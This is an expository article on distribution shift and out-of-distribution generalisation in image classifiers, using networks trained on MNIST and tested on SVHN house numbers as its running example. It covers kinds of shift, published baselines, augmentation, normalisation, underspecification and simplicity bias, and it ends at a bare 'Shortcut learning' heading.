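# Distribution shift and out-of-distribution generalisation in image classifiers, with the transfer from MNIST to SVHN as the example

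## Training data, test data and the two digit collections

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Distribution shift is any difference between the images and labels in the training data and those in later use. Out-of-distribution generalisation means staying accurate despite that difference. Classifiers often fail at this, and the usual accuracy test doesn't detect the failure because the test images normally come from the same source as the training images.

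A standard small example of distribution shift uses two collections of digit images. MNIST contains scanned handwritten digits, and SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from photographs of buildings. A convolutional network trained on MNIST misclassifies about one in a hundred new MNIST digits. *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation* (French, Mackiewicz and Fisher, 2018) reports that such a network classifies only 25.4% of SVHN digits correctly, compared with about 96% for the same kind of network trained on SVHN.

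### Training and testing a classifier

A greyscale image is stored as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across this image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. A filter with suitable weights gives a large number wherever the image contains a vertical edge, for example. Later layers apply further filters to these results and can detect corners, loops and whole strokes. The layers that turn the image into a vector of numbers make up the feature extractor. A last layer uses this vector to compute a score for each of the ten classes. The softmax function then converts the scores into class probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all ten exponentials. The network predicts the class with the highest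 probability.

A convolutional network learns its filters during training. *Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to House Numbers Digit Classification* (Chintala and LeCun, 2012) contrasts this feature learning with many earlier vision systems, which relied on hand-designed features. The weights start out random. For each labelled training image, the network computes a probability for each digit, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct digit. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.1 gives 2.3, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The training program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss over a small batch of images (256 at a time in most of French and colleagues' digit experiments) and moves on to the next batch.

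A low loss on the training images doesn't show that a network will classify new images well, since a large network can memorise the training images. Developers therefore hold back some labelled images and measure the error rate on them. If the n held-out images are independent draws from the same distribution as the training images, their error rate ν estimates the error rate on further images from that distribution, with a 95% margin of roughly ±2√(ν(1−ν)/n). Yadav and Bottou (2019) calculate in *Cold Case* that an error rate of 1% on MNIST's 10,000 test images has a margin of ±0.2 percentage points.

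The formula holds only for that one distribution. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) writes the error on a new distribution as the error on the old one plus a term for the change. A million more held-out images from the old source would make the estimate of the old error more precise but would not help estimate the added term.

### Kinds of shift

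Write x for an image and y for its label. The source is the distribution p(x, y) that supplies the labelled training images, and the target is the distribution q(x, y) on which the developer tests or uses the classifier. Distribution shift means that p and q differ in any way at all. To say how they differ, one can split the joint distribution into two factors, and there are two ways to do it:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

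The left-hand split describes sampling an image and then its label, while the right-hand split describes sampling a digit and then an image of that digit.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, if a post office replaces its scanner, every stroke may come out thinner and greyer, but an image of a 7 still has the label 7. Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. If the office starts to process a form full of round thousands, with the same scanner and writers, zeros become far more common but look the same as before.

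The labelling rule p(y | x) can also change, which Zhao calls concept shift. Some Europeans write the digit 1 with a long upstroke, and an American reader may take it for a 7. The correct label for the same strokes then depends on who wrote them, so a classifier that sees only the strokes cannot be right for both groups.

A further difficulty is that the target may include images outside the source's support, the set of images that the source distribution can produce with non-zero probability. For example, the source might contain light digits on black and the target the photographic negatives of the same digits. People can read both, so the labelling rule has not changed and this is still covariate shift. But no source image has a bright background, so the source labels do not constrain how the classifier handles one. Zhao notes that a predictor can be perfect on everything observed in the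 source and arbitrary on the target's support, so any error bound for a new distribution has to assume some relation between the source and target.

The names for these shifts stand for assumptions about what stays stable. Zhao thinks the most common mistake is to use a name without checking whether its assumption is believable.

### MNIST

MNIST was created because of a distribution shift between two parts of a handwritten digit collection released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Census Bureau employees wrote the part meant for training, and high-school students wrote the part meant for testing, which was much harder to read. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *THE MNIST DATABASE* that sensible conclusions from a learning experiment should not depend on which part is used for training and which for testing, so they mixed the two. Their training set of 60,000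 images and test set of 10,000 each draw about half their digits from each group, and no writer appears in both sets. The collection was ready by the summer of 1994, and they recommend it to people who want to try learning methods on real data without much preparation.

LeCun and colleagues scaled each MNIST digit to fit a box of 20×20 pixels, kept its proportions, and placed it in a field of 28×28 pixels with its centre of mass in the middle. The files code the paper as 0 and the ink as 255, so a network receives high numbers for strokes and zeros for nearly everything else. Display software normally shows high values as light, so the digits appear as light strokes on black. Each image contains one digit, always at about the same size and place. Humans recognise essentially all of them, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

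Even quite old programs classify most MNIST test digits correctly. The list of results from MNIST's makers gives 12% error for a simple linear classifier and 0.95% for LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, trained without altered copies of the images. Decades of experiments on the same 10,000 test images could have made such error rates too low. Yadav and Bottou were able to check this because the makers had originally prepared 60,000 test digits and released only 10,000. They reconstructed the 50,000 lost digits from the NIST files and tested a variant of LeNet-5 that they had trained on MNIST. Its error was 0.82% on the official test set and 1.08% on the recovered digits, so the official test set understated the in-distribution error by about a quarter of a percentage point.

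The test set still contains some of the old shift. Yadav and Bottou found that 48 Census Bureau employees wrote 4,999 of its images, which are so clean that they contribute little to the total error. The same network would score noticeably worse on a test set written only by students.

### SVHN

The SVHN digits come from Google's Street View photographs. Netzer, Wang and colleagues, from Google and Stanford University, introduced the collection in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011). They wanted to read street numbers automatically so that maps could place addresses more exactly and show the right building when a user searches for one. They downloaded photographs of urban areas in various countries and ran a detector over them to find likely house numbers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then marked and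 transcribed the single digits. The collection has 73,257 training digits, 26,032 test digits and 531,131 extra digits that are somewhat easier.

The version of SVHN that resembles MNIST consists of colour crops of 32×32 pixels. Netzer and colleagues took the box around each digit, extended its shorter side until the box was square, and resized it. Most digits are taller than they are wide, so the box usually widens and takes in neighbouring digits. *Deep Sparse Representation-based Classification* (2019) notes that many of the images contain several digits. The task is to name the one in the centre, a rule that MNIST doesn't need because each of its images contains only one digit.

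The resizing also hides large differences in quality. In the original photographs the characters range from 9 to 403 pixels in height, with a median of 28, so some crops are blurry enlargements. Fonts, colours and lighting vary from house to house. The digit may be lighter or darker than its background. To match the range of intensities in SVHN, French and colleagues included negatives of the MNIST digits.

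Netzer and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the test set at 98.0%. Most human errors came from very low resolution or from confusing the digit with its background. The best program in their comparison reached 90.6%, and a year later Chintala and LeCun reached 95.10% with a convolutional network. House numbers are harder than MNIST, but a network trained on labelled house numbers can classify them accurately, so the difficulty of the images alone does not explain an accuracy of 25%.

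### Giving one network both kinds of image

A network built for 32×32 colour images takes 3,072 numbers as input (32 × 32 × 3), but an MNIST image has only 784. French and colleagues therefore padded each MNIST image to 32×32, which adds two pixels on every side if the digit stays in the middle, and copied the single grey channel into the red, green and blue channels. One can instead convert SVHN to greyscale, as Netzer and colleagues did for their own classifiers.

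Either step gives the arrays the same shape but does not remove the differences in their content. A padded MNIST digit still fits within a 20-pixel box surrounded by a wide black margin, while an SVHN digit normally fills the full 32 pixels of height, which makes it about 1.6 times as tall. The labels for zero also differ. *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset*, Stanford University's download page, gives the digit 0 the label 10, whereas MNIST gives it the label 0. A developer who forgets to recode it has in effect changed the labelling rule by accident, and will count every correctly read zero as an error.

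### Class frequencies

The digits are also unequally common. *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020) lists the share of each digit in both test sets, here in rounded percentages:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SVHN | 7 | 20 | 16 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

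Each training set has nearly the same digit shares as its test set. The ten digits are almost equally common in MNIST, but in SVHN the digit 1 is more than three times as common as the digit 9, because house numbers are short and low digits dominate them. *Unsupervised Disentanglement of Content and Style via Variance-Invariance Constraints* (2024) observes that very few SVHN images contain an 8 or a 9. A program that ignored the image and always answered "1" would score 20% on SVHN, only five percentage points below the network trained on MNIST, which scores 25%.

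The uneven digit frequencies could not cause such a collapse by themselves. If the images within each class stayed as they are in MNIST and only the frequencies changed to those of SVHN, the new error would be the sum of q(y) e(y) over the ten digits, where q(y) is the frequency of digit y in SVHN and e(y) is the error rate on that digit. The share of 1s grows the most, from 11% to 20%, a factor of about 1.8. The total error can grow by at most that factor, so LeNet-5's error would rise from 0.95% to at most about 1.7%.

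The change from MNIST to SVHN is close to a pure covariate shift, since a person would label any given image the same way in both collections. The class frequencies also differ, but this is not a label shift because the images within each class differ too. The supports hardly overlap, since a photograph of a house number is very unlikely to show a perfectly grey digit on a perfectly black background.

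### What a developer may have from the target

The ways to handle a shift depend on the available data. A developer with plenty of labelled target images can train on them, as in ordinary supervised learning. But labelling takes a lot of work. Netzer and colleagues set their detector to a low threshold to avoid favouring easy signs, and 99% of the patches that the human labellers then checked were false alarms.

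Unlabelled images are much easier to obtain than labelled ones, and Street View has billions of them. Training on labelled source images together with unlabelled target images is called unsupervised domain adaptation. The developer can measure how the target images differ from the source images, but cannot check whether any prediction on a target image is correct. Researchers simulate this setting by withholding the labels of the SVHN training images, and French and colleagues used the test images only for the final score. Researchers still use MNIST and SVHN for this purpose, and *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) includes both among its digit benchmarks.

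Sometimes the developer has no target data, perhaps because nobody knows yet where the classifier will be used. Training for an unknown target is called domain generalisation. Zhao describes it as a search for structure that stays stable across several observed sources. With MNIST as the only source, the developer cannot compare sources and has to guess which variations will matter. The baseline for every remedy is the source-only model, which is trained on labelled source images without target data.

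Published experiments do not always separate the last two settings cleanly. French and colleagues chose how strongly to alter the brightness and contrast of their MNIST digits based on the variation in SVHN. This was legitimate because the SVHN images were available in their setting. Someone who had never seen a house number could have made the same choice only by luck, so results obtained with those adjustments are not evidence of what domain generalisation can do.

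## How an MNIST classifier fails on house numbers

Most published scores for MNIST classifiers on SVHN come from domain adaptation papers, which use a source-only model as a baseline for their own methods. The 25.4% reported by French and colleagues is the average of five independent runs. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) reports 27.9%. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Saito, Ushiku and Harada, 2017) reports 37.2%, or 34.9% with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs by their mean and standard deviation over a batch of images. It also quotes 30.5% from earlier work.

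The table below gives these scores in per cent, and scores for networks trained on SVHN and tested on MNIST. One of the SVHN-to-MNIST scores comes from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014).

| Classifier | MNIST to SVHN | SVHN to MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| French and colleagues | 25.4 | 66.5 |
| Shu and colleagues | 27.9 | 77.0 |
| Earlier work quoted by Saito and colleagues | 30.5 | – |
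| Saito and colleagues, with batch normalisation | 34.9 | 70.1 |
| Saito and colleagues, without batch normalisation | 37.2 | 68.1 |
| Ganin and Lempitsky | – | 59.2 |
| Trained on labelled target images (French and colleagues) | 95.7 | 99.6 |
| Always answering "1" | 20 | 11 |

Always answering "1" scores 20% on SVHN, which is the best a program can expect to do if it ignores the image. All the MNIST networks in the table exceed 20%, so they extract some information about the digit, though very little in the runs by French and colleagues.

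### Why the baselines differ

Variation in SVHN accuracy comes much more from random choices during training than from the size of the test set. With 26,032 images, an accuracy near 25% has a 95% margin of only about ±0.5 percentage points, but the five runs of French and colleagues had a standard deviation of 2.8 points on SVHN. When they trained and tested the same network design on MNIST, the standard deviation was 0.08 points. The training loss contains nothing about house numbers, so networks with nearly the same accuracy on MNIST can differ by several points on SVHN.

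Shu and colleagues' result of 27.9% is within one standard deviation of the 25.4%, so the two agree. Saito and colleagues' 34.9% is more than three standard deviations above the 25.4%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Batch normalisation doesn't explain the difference either. It lowered Saito and colleagues' score by 2.3 points from MNIST to SVHN and raised it by 2.0 points from SVHN to MNIST, and they concluded that its effect on source-only training was unclear.

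The networks differ more. French and colleagues used nine convolutional layers with 128 to 512 filters each, and Shu and colleagues used nine with 64 each. Saito and colleagues took their network from Ganin and Lempitsky, whose designs have only two or three convolutional layers. A smaller network may pick up fewer details peculiar to MNIST, but this is a guess, because none of these papers varied depth alone.

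Tuning may also have affected the baseline's score. Saito and colleagues used 1,000 labelled SVHN images to choose training settings such as the learning rate. If they chose the baseline's settings the same way, its score benefited from target labels that a strict source-only model does not have.

These differences are large enough to change whether an adaptation method appears to help. Saito and colleagues list Ganin and Lempitsky's method at 35.7% on SVHN, below the 37.2% that Saito and colleagues' own network scores without adaptation. It is safer to compare a method with the source-only model from the same paper. Shu and colleagues do this in a separate table, which lists each method's gain over the baseline in its own paper.

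### The reverse direction

A network trained on SVHN classifies 59% to 77% of MNIST digits correctly, about twice the accuracy of an MNIST-trained network on SVHN. The difference in difficulty between the two test sets explains little of this gap, because networks trained on labelled images from the dataset they are tested on score 95.7% on SVHN and 99.6% on MNIST.

Ganin and Lempitsky expected the asymmetry because SVHN is more diverse. To get a low loss on house numbers, a network has to recognise the same digit whether it is pale on a dark door or dark on a pale wall. A clean light digit on black is then fairly close to images it has already learned to classify. MNIST contains no comparable variation, so a network can get a low loss on it without learning to handle such changes.

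Saito and colleagues note that some SVHN images contain neighbouring digits and that MNIST digits are centred. Every stroke in an MNIST image belongs to the digit being classified, so a network trained on MNIST can treat any stroke as evidence of that digit's class. When a house-number image includes a neighbouring digit, some of that evidence comes from the neighbour. A network trained on SVHN must learn to discount neighbouring digits, which does not reduce its accuracy on MNIST because MNIST images have none.

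Shu and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of intrinsic dimensionality, the number of independent quantities needed to describe how the images vary. MNIST has a much lower intrinsic dimensionality than SVHN. Slant, stroke thickness and the shape of the loops cover much of the variation in MNIST, while describing SVHN also requires colours, lighting, blur and surroundings.

The networks' features fit these explanations. Ganin and Lempitsky fed MNIST and SVHN images into a network and plotted its internal activations with t-SNE, which maps long vectors to points on a plane so that similar vectors tend to be close together. The two datasets formed clearly separate groups when the network was trained on MNIST, but were much more intermixed when it was trained on SVHN. The label predictor of an MNIST-trained network therefore receives vectors from SVHN images that are unlike those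 it was trained on.

These maps do not show why the features differed, though, and separation does not necessarily mean failure. After Saito and colleagues adapted their network to SVHN, its accuracy was clearly higher and the SVHN digits were easier to tell apart from one another, but the two collections still appeared separate on their map. Mixing is best seen as a common symptom of good transfer.

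Training on the more varied SVHN images only partly prepares a network for MNIST. Networks trained on SVHN still misclassify 23% to 41% of MNIST digits, which people read almost without error. House numbers are mostly printed or cast, so they do not cover the variety of handwriting, and MNIST digits are also smaller within the frame. The lowest accuracy in the table, 59.2%, may be partly due to difficulties in training. Ganin and Lempitsky found SVHN difficult to train on, with an error rate that stayed high for the first 150 passes through the data.

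### Moving and distorting the training digits

MNIST and SVHN differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the 25.4% alone which differences matter. One way to find out is to change a single property of the training digits and measure the effect on the SVHN score. French and colleagues trained their source-only model with four sets of random changes, each adding to the one before. They also trained a network on labelled SVHN images with the same changes. The table gives the accuracy on SVHN in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

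| Random changes to the training images | Trained on MNIST | Trained on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise only | 25.4 ± 2.8 | 95.7 ± 0.1 |
| Also shifts of up to 2 pixels | 24.9 ± 3.3 | 96.2 ± 0.1 |
| Also affine distortions | 28.7 ± 1.6 | 96.7 ± 0.1 |
| Also negatives, contrast and brightness | 62.0 ± 3.9 | 97.2 ± 0.1 |

An affine distortion multiplies the coordinates of every pixel by a 2×2 matrix, which can stretch, squeeze, slant or slightly rotate the digit. French and colleagues drew the matrix at random for each image:

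The matrix is A = [ 1 + a, b ; c, 1 + d ], where a, b, c and d are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1.

A point 10 pixels to the right of the centre typically moves about one pixel sideways and one pixel up or down. Shifts changed the SVHN score by less than the spread between runs, and affine distortions added only about four points.

The experiment shows that small geometric changes do not repair the classifier, but size and position may still matter, because it did not test changes of the right size. A distortion would have to stretch an MNIST digit by a factor of about 1.6 to reach the usual height of an SVHN digit. With a standard deviation of 0.1, that is six standard deviations from the mean and practically never occurs.

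Small geometric changes helped a great deal when French and colleagues also tested MNIST networks on USPS, a second collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Accuracy was 82.0% with pixel noise alone, 95.4% with the shifts, and 96.3% with affine distortions. USPS digits look much like MNIST digits, so small differences in placement accounted for a large part of the remaining error. On SVHN, the network fails for another reason before placement matters.

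### Changing brightness and contrast

The last row of the table adds changes in intensity. French and colleagues turned some of the MNIST digits into negatives at random, multiplied the pixel values by a random factor between 0.25 and 1.5, and added a random offset between −0.5 and 0.5. If black is −1 and white is 1, a factor of 0.25 and an offset of 0.5 turn black into 0.25 and white into 0.75, so a white digit on black becomes a light grey digit on a somewhat darker grey. The same factor and offset turn the negative of that image into a darker grey digit on a lighter background.

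Accuracy on SVHN rose from 28.7% to 62.0%, by far the largest gain from any of the changes. The digits' shapes, their labels and the number of handwritten originals stayed the same. A large part of the failure therefore comes from the stroke and background intensities, and what the network learned about shapes is more useful on house numbers than one would conclude from the 25.4% figure.

The arithmetic of a single filter shows how low or reversed contrast could contribute to these failures. A filter with the weights −1, 2, −1 gives a high value for a thin light line. It gives 510 for an MNIST stroke with the pixel values 0, 255, 0, but only 80 for a faint light stroke with the values 100, 140, 100, and −80 for a dark stroke with the values 140, 100, 140. Many networks replace negative results with zero, and the network of Shu and colleagues multiplies them by 0.1. A person can see the faint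 light stroke and the dark stroke equally well, but the later layers receive a weak signal from the first and almost none from the second. Real networks have many filters, some of which give high values for dark lines, but training on MNIST alone adjusts all of them to full-contrast light strokes on black.

French and colleagues matched these changes to SVHN, so the 62.0% helps to diagnose the gap but is not a fair score for an unknown target. The diagnosis is also limited because they applied negatives, contrast and brightness together, and the table does not show which had the largest effect.

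The gains in the table also depend on the order in which French and colleagues added the changes. Suppose a house number shows a dark digit that is also slightly displaced. A network that can cope with neither property will still fail after training that covers only one of them. Training with shifts and distortions could therefore appear useless until the intensity problem is solved. French and colleagues did not report a source-only model trained with intensity changes but not geometric ones, so some of the 33-point gain may come from combining the two.

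Even with all four changes, the MNIST network stays 35 points below the network trained on SVHN with the same changes. The intensity changes do not alter the larger size of SVHN digits, their fonts, the neighbouring digits or the non-uniform backgrounds.

### Normalising the input

Random changes to the training images try to cover the intensities that will occur later. Shu and colleagues took another route and removed part of the variation from every image before the network received it. Their method, instance normalisation, works on each colour channel of each image separately:

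ℓ(x) = (x − μ(x)) / σ(x)

Here x stands for the pixel values of one channel, μ(x) is their mean and σ(x) is their standard deviation. Batch normalisation uses a similar formula but computes the mean and standard deviation over many images, so it does not remove the differences between images.

A four-pixel image with the values 0, 0, 0 and 200, representing a light stroke on black, has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 86.6, so its normalised values are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. A faded version with the values 100, 100, 100 and 140 has a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 17.3, which gives the same normalised values. After normalisation the network receives the same input for both images, so whatever it learns about the first also holds for the second.

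Instance normalisation satisfies ℓ(γx + β) = ℓ(x) for any offset β and any positive factor γ, provided that the channel is not uniform. A negative factor reverses the signs. The dark stroke 140, 140, 140, 100 becomes 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73, which are the values for the light stroke with their signs reversed. Instance normalisation therefore removes differences in overall brightness and contrast, but it does not make a dark digit on a light wall any more similar to the MNIST training images.

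Shu and colleagues raised their source-only accuracy on SVHN from 27.9% to 40.9% by normalising the input. This step uses only the image itself, so it needs no statistics from SVHN. They justify it with the general observation that the overall intensity of a channel is not critical for most visual tasks. The 40.9% is therefore closer to a fair score for an unknown target than the 62.0% of French and colleagues, although Shu and colleagues also knew which datasets they would test on.

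The 21-point difference between the two scores may have several causes. Only French and colleagues covered negatives, but they also distorted their digits, and the two groups used different networks. The comparison does support the conclusion that overall brightness and contrast cause part of the failure, and that correcting only these two leaves most house numbers misclassified.

Normalisation also helped in the reverse direction, from SVHN to MNIST, raising the score from 77.0% to 82.4%. It helped less here because the SVHN training images already covered many intensities.

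### MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds

Overall brightness and contrast are the same everywhere in an image, but real backgrounds vary from place to place. Ganin and Lempitsky made a collection that changes only this side of MNIST. For each MNIST digit they cut a random patch from a colour photograph and computed the absolute difference of the two images at every pixel and in every colour channel:

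output = | digit − photograph |

The output is the photograph where the digit image is 0 and the photograph's negative where the digit image is 255. For example, a stroke over photograph pixels of value 80 comes out at 175, lighter than its surroundings, while a stroke over pixels of value 200 comes out at 55, darker than its surroundings. The same digit can therefore be light in one place and dark in another, and it nearly vanishes where the photograph is mid-grey.

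The resulting dataset, MNIST-M, has the same handwriting as MNIST, at the same size and position. Ganin and Lempitsky consider it only slightly harder for people to classify, but their network trained on MNIST classified only 57.5% of MNIST-M digits correctly. A network trained on labelled MNIST-M images reached 98.9%. Shu and colleagues got 58.5% with a model trained only on MNIST, and Saito and colleagues got 57.1% with batch normalisation and 59.1% without it.

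This comparison changes only the appearance of the stroke and background, keeping fonts, digit size, neighbouring digits and class frequencies the same. A change in appearance alone can therefore lower an MNIST classifier's accuracy by about 40 points. This figure does not measure how much appearance contributes to the errors on SVHN, because the backgrounds differ. A house wall is often plainer than a random patch of a photograph, and no real house number reverses its contrast with the background partway along a stroke.

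Instance normalisation had almost no effect here. It raised the score of Shu and colleagues' classifier from 58.5% to 59.9%, compared with a gain of 13 points on SVHN. This is consistent with the formula, which subtracts one mean and divides by one standard deviation for the whole channel. Instance normalisation can therefore undo a uniform fading of the image, but it cannot flatten a background that changes from pixel to pixel. Nor can it remove a shadow across half of a house number.

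### Synthetic printed digits

Ganin and Lempitsky also generated 500,000 images of one-, two- and three-digit numbers from Windows fonts, varying the position, orientation, blur, and stroke and background colours. A network trained only on these synthetic images classified 86.7% of SVHN digits correctly. Shu and colleagues got 86.9%, French and colleagues 86.9% to 87.5% depending on the geometric changes used, and Saito and colleagues 84.1% to 85.5%.

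These scores show that a network can learn to classify most house numbers from computer-drawn digits, if the digits vary in roughly the right ways. The MNIST network therefore did not fail simply because it had never seen real photographs of house numbers. Synthetic digits differ from MNIST in their printed shapes, colours, placement, blur and neighbouring digits, and there are about eight times as many of them. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap between 25% and 87%, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause.

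Ganin and Lempitsky also set the amount of variation by hand to simulate SVHN, so neither their 87% nor the 62.0% from French and colleagues is a fair score for an unknown target.

Networks trained on synthetic digits still score lower on SVHN than networks trained on labelled SVHN images. The gap was almost six points in Ganin and Lempitsky's experiments, where the network trained on SVHN scored 92.4%, and about nine points in those of French and colleagues. Ganin and Lempitsky name the structured clutter in the background of SVHN images as the biggest remaining difference between the two collections. Their generator varied the background colour, but a real house number may have a door frame, a screw or a brick beside it, whose edges can look much like the strokes of a digit.

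## Why a classifier learns rules that hold only in its training data

A network trained on MNIST fails on the house numbers in SVHN partly because the pixel intensities differ, even where a person would see the same shape. A classifier that uses only two pixels illustrates how training can produce such a failure.

### Two rules that fit the same images

In a hypothetical training set of 0s and 1s, every stroke pixel has the value 255 and every other pixel has the value 0. Each 1 has a stroke through the centre of the image, and each 0 has a hole there. The centre pixel has value c, and a corner pixel, which is always background, has value b. A brightness rule classifies an image as a 1 if c is above 128. A contrast rule classifies it as a 1 if c and b differ by more than 20, whichever is larger.

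| Image | c | b | Brightness rule | Contrast rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light 1 on black | 255 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Light 0 on black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark 1 on white | 0 | 255 | 0 | 1 |
| Dark 0 on white | 255 | 255 | 1 | 0 |

Both rules classify every training image correctly and would do the same for any number of held-out images from the same source. On the negatives, the brightness rule gets every image wrong and the contrast rule gets none wrong. The brightness of the centre is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the source but not in the target.

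More light-on-black images would not help, because b is 0 in all of them and c − b therefore equals c. The training images also don't determine the contrast rule's threshold. A threshold of 200 fits them as well as 20 does, but it misclassifies a faint 1 with c = 140 and b = 100.

The rule a network learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into its architecture, loss and training procedure. A very small network might compute the score w₀ + w₁c + w₂b and answer "1" if the score is positive. In ordinary gradient training, each weight changes in proportion to the input it multiplies. Since b is always 0, w₂ keeps its random starting value while w₁ grows, and the network learns a rule close to the brightness rule.

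This network cannot represent the contrast rule with any weights. To get both 1s in the table right, it needs w₀ + 255w₁ > 0 and w₀ + 255w₂ > 0, which add up to 2w₀ + 255(w₁ + w₂) > 0. To get both 0s right, it needs w₀ < 0 and w₀ + 255(w₁ + w₂) < 0, which add up to 2w₀ + 255(w₁ + w₂) < 0, contradicting the first sum. A network with a hidden layer can compute the contrast rule, but training on light-on-black images does not penalise it for learning a different rule.

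A convolutional network applies the same filters to strokes and background, so training on MNIST changes its weights, unlike w₂. But its response to bright backgrounds remains just as undetermined.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different classifiers with about the same accuracy on held-out source images. Those classifiers may perform very differently on target images, and a pipeline that checks only source accuracy cannot pick the one that performs best there.

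They contrast this with structural failures, in which the most accurate classifier for the source has to use a spurious feature. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, so a network that ignored the ink would lose accuracy on the source. In the digit case, a classifier could label house numbers correctly without losing accuracy on MNIST, because people label both datasets by the same rule and almost no image could belong to both.

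To measure underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network 50 times, changing only the random seed. They used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then tested all 50 trained networks on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the corruptions at their strongest level.

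| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, brightness changed | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet, contrast changed | 9.1 | 0.8 |

The spread in accuracy among the copies was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also poorly predicted which copies would do best on the corrupted ones. Similarly, the scores of ten classifiers of retinal photographs, which differed only in the random start of their last training stage, varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. The scores of French and colleagues' five MNIST networks also varied far more on SVHN than on MNIST.

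Random variation explains only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the mean accuracy of the 50 networks by 56 points, and a network two standard deviations above the mean would still score below 25%. All five networks trained on digits also did badly on SVHN. Changing the seed is a conservative test, as D'Amour and colleagues point out, because it finds only some of the classifiers that fit the source data equally well. There may be better classifiers that ordinary training almost never finds, which suggests that the training procedure favours certain rules.

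### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that classifies as well as possible using that feature alone. In the two-pixel example, one straight line in the plane of c and b separates the two training images, but separating all four images in the table takes at least two.

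Their main image experiment paired MNIST digits with photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each image in one class combined a 0 with a car, and each image in the other combined a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart almost perfectly. GoogLeNet, one of the four convolutional networks they tested, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

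Shah and colleagues trained the networks on 50,000 joined images, then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. This breaks the link between that half and the label. When they randomised the vehicle photographs, the networks' scores stayed essentially the same. When they randomised the digits, the scores became unrelated to the correct class. All four networks had learned to use only the digit.

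Networks also preferred simple features in harsher tests on artificial data. A network given one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive, used only the simple one. In another test, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored 94% to 95%, although the same kind of network reached 100% once Shah and colleagues removed that feature. Simplicity bias can therefore lower accuracy on the source data as well.

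It has been proved for one small case that a network with one hidden layer puts more weight on the simpler of two predictive inputs. Each training example has d inputs. One separates the classes with a single threshold, another needs two thresholds, and the rest are noise. After training, the network's weight on the single-threshold input is roughly √d times its weight on the two-threshold input, which hardly moves from its starting value.

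The cross-entropy loss helps explain why a classifier learns rules that hold only in its training data. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's score is p − 1. Its size is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but 0.01 at p = 0.99. Once a simple rule makes the network confident and correct on the training images, little gradient remains for learning anything else.

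Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, similarly argue that the loss rewards features that predict the label but does not reward accounting for all the evidence of the class in an image. To see what a trained network ignores, they built one that can run backwards. They combined the ten class scores from one MNIST image with all the other internal values from a second image, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second digit but had exactly the class scores of the first. The same procedure worked on ImageNet with all 1,000 scores. The scores evidently depended on much less of the image than a person uses.

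It is less clear how far simplicity bias explains failures on ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work relied on partly artificial datasets because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) again used MNIST images joined to CIFAR-10 images, and found that longer training did not remove the bias. In a natural photograph, the simple and complex evidence are not in separate parts of the image, so experimenters cannot swap one and keep the other.

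### Shortcut learning

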